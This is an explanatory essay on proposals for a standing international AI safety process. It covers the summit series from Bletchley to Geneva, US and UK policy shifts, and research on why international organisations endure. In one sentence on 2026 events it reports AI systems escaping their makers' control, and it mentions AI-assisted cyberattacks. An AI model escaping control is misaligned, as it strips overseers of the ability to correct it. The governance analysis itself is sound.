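# Proposals for an enduring international AI Safety Process that outlasts changes of government

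## What the proposed AI Safety Process is

The AI Safety Process is a proposed standing international effort to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control in AI systems. It would continue whichever governments are in power. Yi Zeng proposed it in *The AI Safety Process*, a text of under 300 words published on 6 January 2025. Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which a bureau of the city government supervises, according to Beijing Normal University. He also served on the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI. When he wrote, governments had held two international summits on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and a third was five weeks away in Paris. No treaty or permanent staff connected these meetings, and each depended on one government, or two in the case of Seoul, agreeing to hold it.

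### Zeng's argument

Zeng writes that academics and companies started the work, with papers and conferences going back at least to the 2015 AI Safety Conference in Puerto Rico. New risks and open letters then drew rapidly growing attention to it. He cites two letters, the March 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments and the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, records in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that he had signed both.

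He says that all this heavily influenced governments, and that governments now lead. His examples are the Bletchley summit and the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in November 2024. These institutes are government bodies that test powerful AI systems and study their risks. But he warns that changes of government make it uncertain whether these efforts will continue.

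Zeng doesn't point to a case of this, but his examples include two. Rishi Sunak's government convened the Bletchley summit and lost office in July 2024. The Biden administration launched the institute network and had two weeks left when Zeng published. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) that the work appeared to have survived the British change of government. But they called it somewhat fragile and expected the American election to be the bigger test.

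Zeng proposes turning these efforts into an "enduring, inclusive, community-driven AI Safety Process" that no single country or organisation should own. Universities, companies, civil society, governments and intergovernmental organisations (standing bodies whose members are states, such as the United Nations or the OECD) would contribute within one coordinated framework, flexible enough for different perspectives. He adds that safety is only one side of AI governance and that people should consider it together with the development and use of the technology. He gives "credible intergovernmental organisations" a major role in coordination and in keeping the process stable, continuous and effective.

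That last sentence seems to conflict with "community-driven". In a community-driven process, the researchers, companies and civic groups who do the work also decide its course, whereas states decide in an intergovernmental organisation, and Zeng has just identified changes of government as the cause of the problem. The conflict may be mild, because one election replaces only one delegation among dozens, or among 193 at the UN, so the organisation as a whole should shift less than any of its members. The organisation could also limit itself to coordinating, arranging the meetings and keeping the records while scientists settled the content. But "a major role" could mean either coordinating or deciding, and Zeng does not say which he means.

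He also does not specify which institution would coordinate the process, where its money would come from or how it would make decisions. He does not say who would judge whether an organisation is credible, or how a body could run the process for years without coming to own it in practice.

Much of the missing detail is in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published four weeks later. It sets out options for choosing hosts, setting agendas and keeping a secretariat. Zeng is one of the memo's 30 authors, but it should not be treated as his blueprint, because he is in the outermost of its three circles of authorship and the memo states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. Its subject is also narrower than his. Velasco and colleagues want the summits to concentrate on advanced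 AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones of the day, and would give the main role there to a core group of leading countries, whereas Zeng wants a process "for good and for all".

### Events, processes and organisations

Zeng uses the word "process" for something between an event and an organisation. An event is a single meeting, with no obligation to meet again. A process is a series of meetings with work in between, so each meeting builds on the last. An organisation has founding documents, members, staff and a budget, and it continues to exist between meetings.

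The Bletchley summit was a single event. By the autumn of 2024, Brookings analysts could write of a "Bletchley Park process" because a second summit had followed, several countries had set up safety institutes, and those institutes were about to hold a joint meeting. The World AI Cooperation Organization is an example of an organisation rather than a process. *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (MLex, 2026) reports that the chair's statement at China's World AI Conference in July 2026 backed an agreement to establish it.

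Usually, states sign a treaty, the treaty creates a permanent office, and the office convenes the meetings, as with the annual UN climate conferences. The AI summits began without a treaty or a permanent office, and an organisation would have to grow out of them. Velasco and colleagues call this a "reverse" path. It takes few resources and is flexible at the start, but they warn that negotiations may become harder later if countries decide they need a formal framework.

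A mandate is the formal task and authority that states give to a body, often for a fixed term. The summits have had at most an implicit mandate, and Velasco and colleagues argue that a mandate is stronger when the participating countries agree on it explicitly. A secretariat is the permanent staff that runs meetings, keeps records and tracks commitments. Multi-stakeholder means open to companies, scientists and civil society as well as governments. Switzerland, for instance, plans multi-stakeholder consultations in the months before it hosts the 2027 summit (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

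The host of an AI summit is the government that holds the meeting, and it has also chosen the guests and set the agenda. The preparations for the 2027 summit in Geneva show how much a single national government decides. In August 2026 the Swiss cabinet set the summit's strategic direction and put one federal department in charge of the preparations, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate and estimated that the main event would cost about CHF 6 million.

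### The summit series so far

The series of summits that began at Bletchley is the closest existing match to the process Zeng describes. The dates below for the first three meetings come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, and those for New Delhi come from the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026).

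| Place | Date | Host | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration; commissioning of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Frontier AI Safety Commitments by 16 companies; statement of intent that led to the network of safety institutes |
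| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Still to come |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Still to come |

No rule determines which country hosts the next summit. The Swiss government declared its interest and arranged the financing, and the following month President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland was ready to host, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026) reported that the Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit before holding their own. Officials from the two countries will therefore at least have worked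 together before the handover.

The series therefore has hosts through 2028, but Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in a July 2026 follow-up, also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, that it still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, said that month that Switzerland wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). This is close to Zeng's language, but it commits nobody after the Geneva summit.

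### Three questions for any design

Zeng wants the process to ensure "consistency, coordination and scalability" across countries and over time. A working design has to specify how to achieve each of these aims.

To stay consistent over time, the process needs something to carry its work from one meeting, or one government, to the next. The summits managed this once without any formal mechanism. In Seoul, companies promised to present their frameworks for managing risk at the Paris summit, and Velasco and colleagues credit the regular meetings with turning early discussion into such firm commitments. But each meeting depended on finding a willing host. A permanent staff, a treaty obligation, or a scientific report with its own timetable could carry the work instead.

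Velasco and colleagues doubt that any such device is enough, arguing that sustained political will matters more than the particular institutional design. This is a problem for Zeng's proposal, because a new government may lack that will. A defender of the proposal could answer that structure reduces the will required. It takes less enthusiasm to keep attending a meeting that already has a date, a budget and a staff than to convene a new one, and leaving takes a deliberate decision that somebody has to explain. Researchers could test how far this holds in practice by studying the histories of older international bodies.

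Coordination would involve both countries and existing forums. The G7, the G20, BRICS, the OECD and the UN are all working on AI, and when Zeng wrote, China was not a member of the institute network that he cites. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who also co-wrote the Oxford memo, told Senator Bernie Sanders at a public meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026 that existing efforts were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Zeng also spoke at the meeting, and I-AIIG, Tsinghua University, published the transcript as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Xue gave three reasons: people cannot easily foresee the risks, governance moves more slowly than the technology, and geopolitics keeps the major AI countries from designing an effective mechanism together. A coordinating body could help reduce duplicated meetings and reports,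 and perhaps help build a shared view of the risks, but it is much harder to see what it could do about rivalry between the United States and China.

Choosing a coordinator is part of the difficulty. The OECD has experienced staff and already houses the Global Partnership on AI, an older initiative that France and Canada launched. But China is not a member of the OECD, and Velasco and colleagues cite this as an example of how where a secretariat is housed can hinder trust.

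Scalability means that the process can grow without losing its purpose. The summit series has grown. Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley, and the same participants took part in Seoul. Paris drew people from over 100 countries, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), although ap Dafydd (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not join that statement. In New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, according to Aletihad's *AI Impact Summit 2026 adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

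The summits took on more topics as they invited more participants. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", and no summit since has had "safety" in its title. The French organisers of the Paris summit added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. Brookings analysts had warned beforehand that keeping the focus on safety would be key to success, but the series has drifted from that focus.

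Zeng's own standard is harder to apply. He wants people to consider safety together with development and use, so a broader agenda is not a failure by his standard, and it may be necessary to get most of the world to attend. It would be a problem if the meetings kept growing while their work on safety shrank, but his text gives no way to tell when that has happened.

### How Zeng has developed the idea

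Zeng's statements have shifted somewhat on the role intergovernmental organisations should play. Four months before he proposed the process, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024) called for a global framework with the United Nations as its main channel. The January 2025 text refers to intergovernmental organisations without singling out the UN or any other.

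By October 2025 he had taken a position between the two. He said on Chinese television that the world cannot expect one platform to solve every problem, as CGTN's *Expert* (2025) reported. In his view, groups such as the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation deal with their own challenges, and only the UN can connect their efforts, by inspiring the other mechanisms to contribute. This is the clearest division of labour he has offered, but inspiration is a weak power and would not settle a disagreement between two of those bodies.

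In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also launched AIR Net, an international network of researchers on AI development and governance, which they co-chair. Its founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), describes researchers as neutral participants in policymaking who take a long-term view. Members are to meet regularly and produce joint scientific reports, and no election would directly remove them. However, the network works under the Alliance of International Science Organizations, a body for the countries of China's Belt and Road programme, and 22 of the 30 expert members on AIR Net's founding list work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong.

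## How a change of government disrupts international AI safety work

Zeng blames changes of government for the uncertainty around international AI safety work, but a government can also change its mind while in office, and a summit series can pass to a host with other priorities. These causes need different remedies. An organisation with its own staff and budget might continue the work after an election, but it could not stop a sitting president from losing interest, and it could influence the next summit's theme only if it had some say over the agenda. All of these changes happened between 2024 and 2026, several within the same few weeks, so working out which caused what takes care.

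### The new American government in 2025

The handover from Joe Biden to Donald Trump fits Zeng's account best. In November 2024, after Trump won the election but before he took office, the State and Commerce departments were preparing to host the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes. In *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, LaRivee (2024) already recognized that the mission of the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit inside the federal standards agency NIST, might change. He urged the network to keep to technical work, such as methods for testing models, to stay out of political disputes.

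Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Some of the steps that followed took him hours, and others took more than a year.

| Step | Date | Time since inauguration |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's executive order on AI | 20 January 2025 | Same day |
| Refusing to sign the Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Renaming the AI Safety Institute and changing its tasks | 3 June 2025 | 4½ months |
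| Replacing Biden's national-security memorandum on AI | 5 June 2026 | 16½ months |
| Offering grants from a redirected semiconductor fund | 1 July 2026 | 17 months |

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was an instruction to federal agencies. Congress had never voted on it, so his successor was able to revoke it by signature alone. A delegation can block a summit declaration even more easily, by not signing it.

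According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Vice-President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety, then attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Torchio (2025) reports in *The Paris Summit* that the American delegation objected to the final statement's references to existential risk (the danger that AI could end humanity) and environmental impact, and to a role for the UN. Sixty other participants signed the statement.

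The new U.S. administration took until June 2025 to change the AI Safety Institute. That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with AI companies and tests systems for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But it must also assess adversaries' AI systems and represent the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Less than seven months earlier, the same department had co-hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes.

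Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

MacKenzie's reading holds up fairly well for testing inside the United States but much less well for international work. Rachovitsa notes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the United States took no part in the institute network's second and third joint testing exercises. She adds that NIST told scientists who work with CAISI to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Joint testing is about as technical as international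 cooperation gets, so avoiding politics, as LaRivee advises, was not enough to keep the Americans involved.

The slowest steps involved replacing something rather than cancelling it. Trump could also have revoked Biden's national-security memorandum on AI on his first day, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) dates the memorandum's replacement to June 2026. Perhaps the defence and intelligence agencies needed new rules before they could give up the old ones.

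Funding is also slow to change because Congress votes on it, so an administration with a new priority often has to use money from an existing programme. The State Department did this for Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In July 2026 it invited applications for grants of between $1 million and $50 million, using money from a fund that Congress had created in a law to support the semiconductor industry. This took no money from AI safety, because the fund had never been meant for it. The administration was also still working with other countries on AI. At a Pax Silica summit in June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement on the opportunities of AI.

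A government can change the rank of its delegates from one meeting to the next, though rank is an unreliable measure of support. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, went to the Bletchley summit. In July 2026, at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation at the working level. Trump had earlier sent his vice-president, JD Vance, to the Paris summit, but Vance used the visit to reject AI safety, the subject that the summits had started with.

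### Trump's changes of course in 2026

By the summer of 2026 Trump's policy had changed again, without a change of government. In May CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, under Biden.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified procedure for designating the most powerful models and a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST a consultative role, so it is unclear whether CAISI's evaluations will be connected to it.

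In August, Trump administration officials completed the details of their framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government again wanted an early look at new models, as it had under Biden, but outsiders could not see the terms.

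That summer several AI companies disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks. These incidents came too late to explain the May agreements or the June order, but they seem to have influenced what Trump did next. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). He did not treat these events as a reason for international rules, and wrote in a post that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

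Also in September, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in under two years.

The wider renaming suggests that a new name can change little. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, but its programmes and dealings with companies continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Marine Corps told its personnel that the new term covers the same technologies and that the rules on security and responsible use are unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). At the State Department, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official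 communications*, found that the change applied to emails, speeches and job titles but not to legal language.

A new name is therefore weak evidence that an institute's work has changed. Its tasks, staff and publications are better indicators, and at CAISSI these have changed too. Its director lost the job in April 2026, within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

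CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US AI testing center to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reports that the center had stopped publishing its research by November and that, according to two former officials, the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope that being closer to the president will bring attention and money to the center, which gets $10 million a year. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings. The damage to other countries is more immediate, because they cannot use results that the center does not publish.

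None of these events followed an election, so a mechanism that protected the work only when the government changed would not have applied to any of them, including the moves back towards testing.

### Britain's shift came seven months after its election

Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservative one in July 2024, and at first little changed. The British AI Safety Institute stayed open and was due to attend the network's first meeting that November. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, echoed the concerns of Sunak's summit when he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

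Britain visibly broke with its earlier approach in February 2025, seven months after its general election and three weeks after Trump's inauguration, when it declined to sign the Paris statement and renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. If the change of party had been the main cause, the new ministers would probably have acted sooner. It looks more like the new government changed its mind while in office.

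It is harder to establish why Starmer's government changed its mind. According to RUSI, its official reason for refusing to sign was that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American complaint was almost the reverse, as the Americans wanted less about existential risk and the UN. Torchio reports that Starmer's spokesperson was blunter, saying the initiative was not in the country's interest.

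Rachovitsa thinks Britain was aligning itself with the new American priorities. The timing is consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Britain had no Paris statement to reject until February. The renaming is better evidence, since nothing about the summit required it.

If she is right, Zeng's diagnosis applies more widely than it first appears, because an election in one powerful country can change the policy of another. There would also be less reason to expect a large membership to make an organisation stable, because governments that want to stay close to that country may change their policies too.

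When the institute was renamed, its vocabulary also narrowed. Rachovitsa defines AI security as protecting AI systems and infrastructure from malicious actors and other outside threats. AI safety covers the full range of risks to people and society, including accidental ones. Staff removed references to unequal outcomes from the institute's public materials and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience".

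She concludes that the institute now works only on security risks, but a later letter from its directors suggests that this is too strong. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, warns about loss of control, the risk furthest from ordinary security work. The directors told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

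The same day, Andy Burnham, also of Labour and prime minister since July 2026, cited the letter to a parliamentary committee and warned that AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it. This turn therefore also followed a change of leader, but that change probably didn't cause it. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office, which suggests he wasn't carrying out a plan he had brought with him. An attack that used AI tools had also forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before. His government had announced a first set of protective measures on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

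Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027, when Britain chairs the group, according to The Straits Times. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and offered other countries the use of the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. His proposed guardrails would keep AI under human control, require developers to be open about risks and incidents, let independent experts check their work, and keep the technology from bad actors.

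The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But a G20 presidency lasts one year, so unless the next host takes up the compact, it will depend on one government's enthusiasm, much as the first summit depended on Sunak's. The compact would also need Trump's agreement, and he has dismissed international guardrails.

### How new hosts changed the theme

The summits moved away from safety for reasons that have little to do with elections. For the Seoul summit in May 2024, when Sunak and Biden were both still in office, the organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, as Torchio describes. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, a name already in use in November 2024, two months before Trump's inauguration. Emmanuel Macron was president of France throughout. India, where Narendra Modi had been prime minister since 2014, called its meeting the AI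 Impact Summit.

The host shaped much more of the Paris summit than its title. Trust in AI was only one of the five themes. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, writes in his RUSI commentary that participating organisations had to arrange sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, was discussed in a back room.

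He also thinks that Paris was partly about adapting to political realities after the American election. The election may explain some of the tone, and American objections clearly affected the argument over the statement. But the summit's name and broader agenda came before the new administration, so the election cannot explain them. If Kamala Harris had won, the United States might have signed the statement, but the meeting would still have been an "Action" summit with safety as a minor subject.

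Zeng's diagnosis therefore explains the American reversal of 2025 and, if Rachovitsa is right, indirectly explains the British one. It does not explain Trump's later changes of course or the new summit themes.

### Research on new leaders and foreign policy

Two national cases are too few to show how often new leaders disrupt international work, but political scientists have studied the question over much longer periods. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) compares how far countries' votes in the UN General Assembly moved when new leaders drew on different social groups from their predecessors, as when a party of business replaces a party of labour, and when they kept the same supporters. A change of supporters tended to bring a change in voting, but less so in democracies.

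Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the work beyond UN votes to alliances, trade and economic sanctions. They examined leadership changes around the world between 1918 and 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. They argue that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy reduces both the incentive and the opportunity for sharp changes. An autocrat may need to satisfy only a small group, so replacing him can replace most of the interests behind a policy. A democratic leader needs far more supporters, many of whom will want the same things as the previous leader's supporters. Parliaments, courts and officials then slow any changes the new leader still wants.

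The effect of a change of leader does not seem to depend much on circumstances abroad. Matthew DiLorenzo and Bryan Rooney found that new leaders were associated with changes in UN voting under a wide range of international conditions, according to Old Dominion University, where DiLorenzo works.

At first sight this research counts against Zeng, because most of the governments that have hosted or will host AI summits are democracies, and their foreign policies should be fairly steady. In *Book Talk*, Mattes (2023) applied the argument to the United States, where policy has been more consistent under recent presidents than people generally assume.

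Yet American policy on AI safety reversed within weeks, plausibly because the usual obstacles to reversing it were missing. Biden's policy rested on an executive order, a small unit in an agency, voluntary agreements with companies and non-binding declarations. Trump could undo all of these without a vote in Congress, whereas Congress would have had a say in undoing a law. Leaving an international organisation also usually takes longer than leaving a declaration unsigned, because its founding treaty often sets a notice period. The finding that democracies are steady may therefore hold only where policy takes a form that is hard to undo, and in 2025 almost no AI safety policy did.

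The statistics have other limits. A UN vote requires little of a government and doesn't show whether it still pays for testing or sends experts to meetings. The votes also cover every subject before the Assembly, so a country's overall record can stay steady while its position on one new subject changes sharply. The statistics are averages over many countries and decades, so they cannot establish what caused the British shift in 2025.

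If research on changes of leader applies to AI, autocracies could change course more sharply than democracies when a leader with different supporters takes over. China's delegations may look like the more dependable partners because the country has had the same leader since 2012, but that could change under such a successor. Designers of a process meant to last for decades should therefore plan for rare, large changes in autocracies as well as frequent, smaller ones in democracies.

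### What survived

The American and British institutes both survived changes of government and still do testing work. Continuity is substantial in Britain. According to Rachovitsa, the British institute helped lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises after its name changed. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, and in November 2026 it brought the prime minister a warning that he then repeated in public.

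The American record is more mixed. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute set up to bring together experts from several departments, has continued to expand under CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The number of companies with testing agreements grew from two to five. The United States mainly lost the work that other countries could see: joint exercises, published results and support for common statements. Work lasted best when a new administration could justify it as national security. That justification gives domestic testing some protection, but it also gives officials a reason to keep the results secret.

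The summits have survived as well. India held the next one even though some governments had not signed the Paris statement and the subject had changed, and two more hosts have since come forward. This is good evidence that the meetings do not depend on any one government's support, even that of the United States. It is much weaker evidence that the work on safety survives, because each host has been free to change the subject of the summits.

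## Why some international bodies survive and others end

Since 1815, international organisations have closed more often than scholars long assumed. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni of the University of Cambridge found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist (cited in Debre and Dijkstra, 2020, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*). Comparing these organisations with the survivors gives some idea of what might help an AI Safety Process to last. But most of this research concerns organisations with a staff and a headquarters, which the AI summits lack.

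### When organisations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Her list covers organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, and she recorded what had become of each by 2015. She treated an organisation as ended if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, another body absorbed or replaced it, or it showed no activity for ten years.

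An organisation's work can continue after the organisation ends in this sense. Successors replaced 61 organisations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and 40 more merged into other bodies. Members dissolved 58 outright and let 48 become inactive.

Young organisations were the most vulnerable. The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended before their twentieth year. When the Geneva summit opens in June 2027, the AI summit series will be less than four years old.

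Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model to estimate how much various features raised or lowered an organisation's risk of ending, compared with others of the same age. European bodies were about seven times as likely to end as bodies with members around the world. Organisations with more members were also more likely to survive, although this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. Technical and scientific bodies lasted longer than economic ones. Security bodies did worst, at least when she counted replacement by a successor as survival.

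The First World War produced a similar pattern. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the war or within ten years of the peace settlement. The 31 survivors had, on average, twice as many members as those that ended. They included the telecommunications agency ITU, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union. Countries on both sides of the war still needed common rules for telegrams and letters.

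AI safety could fall into either the technical or the security group. Shared methods for testing models resemble the standards that kept the telegraph and postal unions useful. But the national-security label that helped testing survive in the United States and Britain may make an international body more fragile.

### Zombie organisations

An organisation can also survive without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) calls an organisation a "zombie" if it keeps its offices open and holds some meetings but makes little progress towards its goals.

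She studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded as much as a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. It was a zombie if it was active but trade fell short of the prediction, and dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* listed it as inactive or left it out. Across the period, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

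Gray attributes the survival of international organisations largely to the quality of their staff and the staff's freedom to make policy. She rated each secretariat's freedom on a scale, with those that take the main decisions themselves at the top. As a proxy for staff ability, she used the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees for working in the secretariat's city. Organisations whose staff had more freedom were more often alive, and those in hardship cities were less often alive. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, placed its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. As Guyana became poorer than its neighbours and Georgetown more violent, the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts.

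Trade is a crude test of whether an organisation is useful. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper. In a policy brief for the United Nations University (2026), Gray now distinguishes four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. An analyst tells them apart by comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record.

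The AI summits are alive in the sense that they still meet. Later hosts turned to subjects other than safety, so "change" may describe the summits' record on safety better than "stagnation". The series could therefore avoid becoming a zombie and still stop doing the safety work that Zeng wants.

A rotating chair can also bring a body to a halt, as one of Gray's cases shows, and the AI series faces the same risk. In 1994 Libya refused to take over the presidency of the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, and the members did not meet in full again until 2012.

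### Large staffs and the risk of death

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's design predicts how long it lasts. They drew a sample of 150 from 534 organisations, balanced by subject and region, and made sure it included prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. To count as alive, an organisation needed at least three members, a plenary meeting at least once every ten years, and a secretariat with an address. By 2014, 89 were still alive and 36 had died. New organisations had replaced another 16, and 9 had merged into existing ones. The researchers counted these 25 separately from the deaths.

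They too used a proportional hazards model, and found that the size of the secretariat was the main predictor of whether a body ended. They divided secretariats at the median, 50 permanent employees, which is also roughly the point where a secretariat begins to work on policy rather than only arranging meetings and translations.

Between 1815 and 2014, an organisation with a large staff had about 23 per cent of the risk of dying faced by one of the same age with a small staff, with the other measured features held equal. For the years since 1945, the figure is about 11 per cent. These percentages come from raising e to the power of the model's coefficients for a large staff, which are −1.46 and −2.22 respectively. Both estimates are imprecise, and the standard error on the first is compatible with anything from about 7 to 80 per cent.

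Organisations whose treaties had flexible clauses on withdrawal and amendment did not clearly last longer, although states often negotiate hard over these clauses so that an organisation can adapt to shocks. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to end in their first ten years or so, and less likely to end after that. As they aged, organisations with one narrow task became more likely to end than those with a general purpose.

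The factors linked to replacement differed from those linked to death. States were more likely to replace an organisation when its members' votes at the UN had diverged, and less likely when they had already invested in elaborate institutions such as courts or enforcement powers.

Debre and Dijkstra also found no clear sign that wars between members, falling national income or the members' level of democracy affected whether an international body ended. The democracy result does not test Zeng's claim that domestic politics causes the uncertainty, because Debre and Dijkstra measured how democratic the members were, not when their governments changed.

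*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leave. Yet when a region's dominant power leaves, the organisation tends to survive, and many such countries later return, often after reforms. This is mildly encouraging for a process that the United States might abandon. But the pattern may arise because dominant powers are more likely to leave organisations that can survive without them.

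### Whether staff are the cause

Debre and Dijkstra give examples of staff fighting for their organisation. When the United States stopped funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in 2018, the agency kept working by lobbying other governments to pay more. UNESCO's staff led the response to a similar crisis after 2011. But these campaigns could succeed only if other governments cared enough to pay.

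States give more staff to the organisations they value and are also less likely to close them, so staff numbers would correlate with survival even if the staff did nothing to keep their organisation alive. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and don't take a side. More statistics of the same kind would not settle the matter, because states do not assign staff at random.

Gaps in the records may also inflate the result. Exact staff numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers are for organisations that ended. The researchers classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, so they may have misclassified some large organisations that ended. Shrinkage before an organisation ended is less of a concern, because older yearbooks showed a fall in staff at only two organisations in the sample.

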